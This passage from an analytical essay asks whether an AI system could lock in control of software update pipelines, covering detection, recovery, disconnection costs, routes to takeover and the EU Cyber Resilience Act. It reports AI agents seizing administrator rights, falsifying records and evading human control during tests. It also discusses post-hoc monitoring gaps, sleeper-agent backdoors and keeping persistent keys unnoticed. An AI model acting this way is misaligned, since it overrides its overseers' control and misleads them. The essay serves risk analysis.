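Still, there are far fewer independent pipelines than software companies. Most desktop computers run Windows, nearly all phones run Android or iOS, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud servers. The number of machines affected can also be a poor guide to the harm. Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty file hit less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations because those machines did important work.

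Variety also has to be in the right place. Suppose a server runs software from 50 publishers, each of which can install updates with full administrator rights and has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that an intruder gets into the server through at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^50

or about 40 per cent. Adding publishers to the same machine makes it less safe. An organisation benefits more from a second kind of machine, with different suppliers, that can do the same job.

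No AI system is known to have taken over a large public pipeline. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside machines, and OpenAI's agents controlled a server for one company's research. An AI system would gain much more if a major publisher gave it a release role. Companies already let AI agents approve some changes that go live automatically, so this seems the more likely way for the premise to come true.

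### Does the right to release include the right to change access?

A careful publisher keeps the right to sign releases separate from the right to change the root keys. Under The Update Framework, someone who holds only the release keys can't sign a new root file, so machines will keep trusting the owners' root keys.

This protects the files that a machine downloads to check an update, but not the machine after it has installed one. Operating system updates usually install with full administrator rights, so a harmful one can overwrite the list of trusted keys on the disk. A phone app normally can't, because the operating system confines it to its own data. Some devices also store their root key in hardware that software can't rewrite.

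The premise therefore holds for most ordinary computers and servers, but not for every device. It also doesn't require an AI system to want lasting power. OpenAI's agents created new administrator accounts within 22 minutes of gaining the rights to do so, and as far as anyone can tell, they were trying to pass a test.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Side effects have often given attackers away. The XZ Utils backdoor slowed logins by half a second, and OpenAI's agents overloaded a server. An AI system that changed millions of machines would give their users many chances to notice something odd.

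But these side effects came from code or agents doing work. An extra key that nobody has used yet doesn't slow anything down. To find it, owners have to compare the keys and accounts on each machine with a separate record of what should be there. If the AI system also maintains that record, the two will match.

People can also see a warning without acting on it, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Carlucci and colleagues write that an order to shut down an AI system can come too late because the warning sits in a queue, or because staff understand it but take too long to get a decision. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI had both described checking agents' sessions only after the sessions ended, so a company could merge a change before its monitor had assessed it. Newer monitors that can block an action reduce this delay if they identify the action as harmful.

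Besides, the changes need to stay unnoticed only until they are widespread. With a mean update delay of 24 hours, a release reaches half of all machines in about 17 hours. An AI system that spread its changes this fast would not need to hide for months, but people would soon be working against it. Lock-in would then depend on whether they could recover without its help and withstand the disruption of doing so.

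### Could people recover without the system?

The best objection to the argument is that people have physical access to their computers and can reinstall the software. Reinstalling a billion computers at half an hour each would take 500 million hours. A million technicians working full time could finish in about twelve and a half weeks, and many owners could reinstall their own. The compromise would be a disaster, but people could recover from it.

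The calculation assumes that technicians have clean software and a way to coordinate the work. Offline copies can provide the software if they predate the harmful code. Suppose a company keeps its backups for 90 days and finds harmful code that arrived 296 days ago, as at SolarWinds. Every backup of its programs will contain that code. The company can still restore its documents and databases if it gets clean programs from elsewhere.

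Many organisations also use one login service for email, device management, recovery keys and emergency instructions. If an AI system controls that service, staff may have sound backups but no way to open them. Organisations can easily prevent this with printed instructions and a few emergency accounts that don't use the login service, but someone has to test them now and then.

Companies may find it harder to avoid depending on AI for the repair itself. Hugging Face used an AI model, which it could run on its own machines, to work through the records of its break-in. A company whose engineers no longer read most of their code might also struggle to decide which version to restore. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen. An agent reads the existing code before each task, and its changes become part of what it reads next time. Over months, the tests and documentation come to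 reflect the agent's judgement, including any consistent mistakes. People would then be checking the agent's work against standards it wrote.

The paper's account of this cycle is an inference from public documents rather than an observation of it in a company. Software written before AI agents became common also gives people an independent fallback, but it gets less useful every year because it lacks later security fixes.

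Recovery paths for ordinary computers need not depend on the compromised system, and today most do not depend on it completely. The premise that recovery does depend on it is much stronger for devices that can receive software by only one route and are hard to reach in person.

### Would people pay to disconnect?

People can unplug the computers that an AI system runs on. OpenAI and Hugging Face both regained control by cutting connections and rebuilding machines. CISA told SolarWinds victims to expect three to five days offline, and organisations survived that.

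Disconnecting would cost far more if the system ran hospital records, payments and the electricity grid. Suppose that leaving it in place costs people *h* a day, while disconnecting and rebuilding costs *C* once. Over *d* days, disconnecting is worthwhile if

h × d > C

If rebuilding costs a company €10 million and the system costs it €1 million a day, disconnecting the system pays for itself after ten days. But if the system does useful work and causes no visible harm, *h* is close to zero or even negative, and the company may never see a reason to act. An AI system that wanted to keep a pipeline would therefore have a reason to run it competently.

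A company that disconnects also bears all of *C*, while much of the benefit goes to others whose machines it might have infected. Governments can correct this with orders or money, though their reach varies. CISA's order to disconnect Orion, for example, applied to federal agencies but not to SolarWinds' thousands of private customers.

A company that could afford to rebuild but prefers to leave the system running does not meet the definition of lock-in. It may meet it later, because the cost of rebuilding rises as the company adds more services and loses staff who know how to run them.

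Somebody also needs the authority to order the disconnection. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI developers' published safety frameworks with a method that checks whether a plan assigns each necessary decision to someone. The frameworks gave someone the authority to widen a deployment, but gave nobody the authority to narrow one or to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system. They described the tools that enforce access rules, such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who keeps the rules up to date. Without that upkeep, exceptions can accumulate over years until a sandbox that works as designed lets almost anything through.

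The companies may have filled these gaps internally. The analysis also models a generic developer, and other analysts might have sorted the same documents differently. OpenAI's August 2026 rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot quickly explain a serious alert partly addresses the criticism. But the rule covers only OpenAI's own work, and after a compromised update someone would also have to decide whether to pause activity on customers' machines.

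### Three routes to lock-in

An AI system could seize a pipeline for itself, hold it on behalf of a few people, or end up in control because everyone came to depend on it. The evidence differs for each route.

| Route | Best evidence for it | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate seizure by an AI system | OpenAI's agents took administrator rights, added accounts and left a stolen key where others found it | That an AI system in a real pipeline tried to keep control for its own sake |
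| An AI system acting for a small group | People already plant backdoors and steal release rights, and hidden behaviour can survive safety training | That anyone has put a secretly loyal AI system in charge of updates |
| Gradual dependence | Companies let AI agents write, review and merge a growing share of code | That a company tried to take this work back and could not |

#### Deliberate seizure

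A compromised pipeline leads to lock-in only if every premise holds while people are trying to stop the system. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents can carry out some of the steps, but they are little evidence about motive, because the agents were trying to pass tests.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. One of their criteria for level 4 is that three or more warning signs appear in a single case. The OpenAI incident arguably meets it, because agents gained access without permission, falsified records and worked together to get around human control. However, level 4 also refers to widespread incidents in systems that people use, and these agents were in training and tests. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. OpenAI's first repair failed, but the company eventually regained control. The paper noted in February 2026 that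 there was no hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, but some had emerged by August.

#### An AI system acting for a small group

A small group might already run the company that publishes the updates, in which case it would not have to steal anything. Its members would still need to hide their actions from colleagues, but there would be fewer colleagues to hide them from if an AI system did most of the work. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control while another has lost it. Customers who can no longer choose what runs on their machines are in much the same position whether the system serves itself or its makers.

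A hidden loyalty in an AI model would resemble the backdoor in Thompson's compiler. If the model helped train its successor, it could pass on the loyalty without leaving it in any code that people read. Compiling the source with a second, independent compiler can expose Thompson's backdoor, but models have no obvious equivalent test, because repeating a training run does not normally produce identical weights.

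There is some experimental evidence that hidden behaviour can last. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers trained it in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often anyone would do this in practice.

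People have shown more interest in lasting access than AI systems have. Jia Tan worked for over two years to get it. But human conspirators are easier to deal with in some ways. A court can order them to hand over keys, and one of them may change sides.

#### Gradual dependence

Lock-in can happen this way without anyone intending it or hiding the changes. People may notice and approve each change without seeing the combined effect.

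Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen at an AI company. Staff grant exceptions to permission rules and remove alerts that have never caught anything. The company makes more changes without adding reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but the decisions all respond to the same pressures and weaken different safeguards at the same time. A new model can then suddenly weaken oversight further if the company has tuned its monitors to the old one.

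This explanation fits what companies have reported about code review, but it comes from a method meant for observing people at work, which the researchers could not do. They also did not estimate how likely it is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, but their paper relies mainly on expert discussions, and a gradual loss of control is not necessarily permanent.

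A dependent company has one large advantage because the AI system isn't resisting. It can hire and train people, practise running services without the agents and take the work back in stages. The case for complete lock-in is therefore weakest for this route, although its early steps have the best evidence. Dependence could still make the other two routes more dangerous, because fewer people would be able to run services without the agents if a hostile system or group arrived later.

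### What the Cyber Resilience Act separates

Law can also divide authority over updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, signed in October 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It lets users and public authorities make some decisions and see some information that would otherwise stay with the manufacturer.

Under the Act, products must install security updates automatically by default where appropriate. Users must be able to postpone an update and easily turn off automatic updates. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security fixes separately from new features. The automatic update rules don't apply to components meant for other products, or to products for professional networks and industrial sites where users would not expect automatic updates.

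Automatic installation speeds up both repairs and harmful releases. The right to refuse updates lets each owner avoid a harmful release, but only an owner who suspects something will use it in time. The manufacturer also writes the software that controls the setting for turning updates off, so a harmful update that is already installed could override the owner's choice. An owner who permanently turns updates off also misses security fixes. The right is probably most useful to people who want to wait a short time before installing each update.

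Several other rules in the Act could help with recovery. Users must be able to reset a product to its original state, which might also restore the original keys, but the Act does not specify that the reset must still work after a malicious update. Manufacturers must keep each security update available for at least ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. This preserves older versions, though an AI system that controlled the manufacturer's servers would control those copies too. Manufacturers must also offer users a way to contact them that is not limited to automated tools, so a customer with a warning about the company's AI system could reach a person.

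#### Incident reports

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident affecting a product's security, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer then has another month to submit a final report. The Act gives malicious code in the channel for security updates as an example of a severe incident. The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it on to teams in other countries where the product is sold, but may delay doing so in exceptional circumstances.

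These teams can warn the public through a channel separate from the manufacturer's pipeline, but they may be too slow to stop a release. With a mean update delay of 24 hours, a bad release reaches 63 per cent of machines by the first deadline and 95 per cent by the second, even if the manufacturer notices it immediately. If the manufacturer doesn't notice, neither deadline starts to run, so the duty would not have shortened the 296 days at SolarWinds.

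It is also unclear how well the rules fit AI agents. Manufacturers have to report flaws that somebody is actively exploiting, which the Act's introduction describes as use by a "malicious actor". It exempts flaws found in good-faith testing. Agents that break into a server to pass a test don't fit either description well. The definition of a severe incident is easier to apply because it depends on the effect, such as whether malicious code could get into a product. But that definition covers products on the market, so a takeover of a company's internal server might not count.

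#### Where the law stands in December 2026

The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Markovic's (2026) *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* reported three days later that the platform for submitting reports was live, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* dates the platform's latest upgrade to 4 November. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. A manufacturer may therefore have to report an attack on an old device without having to repair it, and it doesn't have to search its old products for problems.

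The rules on automatic updates, refusal and resets do not apply until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers are still waiting for most of the technical standards that will help them comply. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first was published on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in development.

Products that reach the market before the 2027 date are exempt from those rules unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A sensor sold in November 2027 could stay in service for 15 years without its owner gaining a right under the Act to postpone an update or reset the device.
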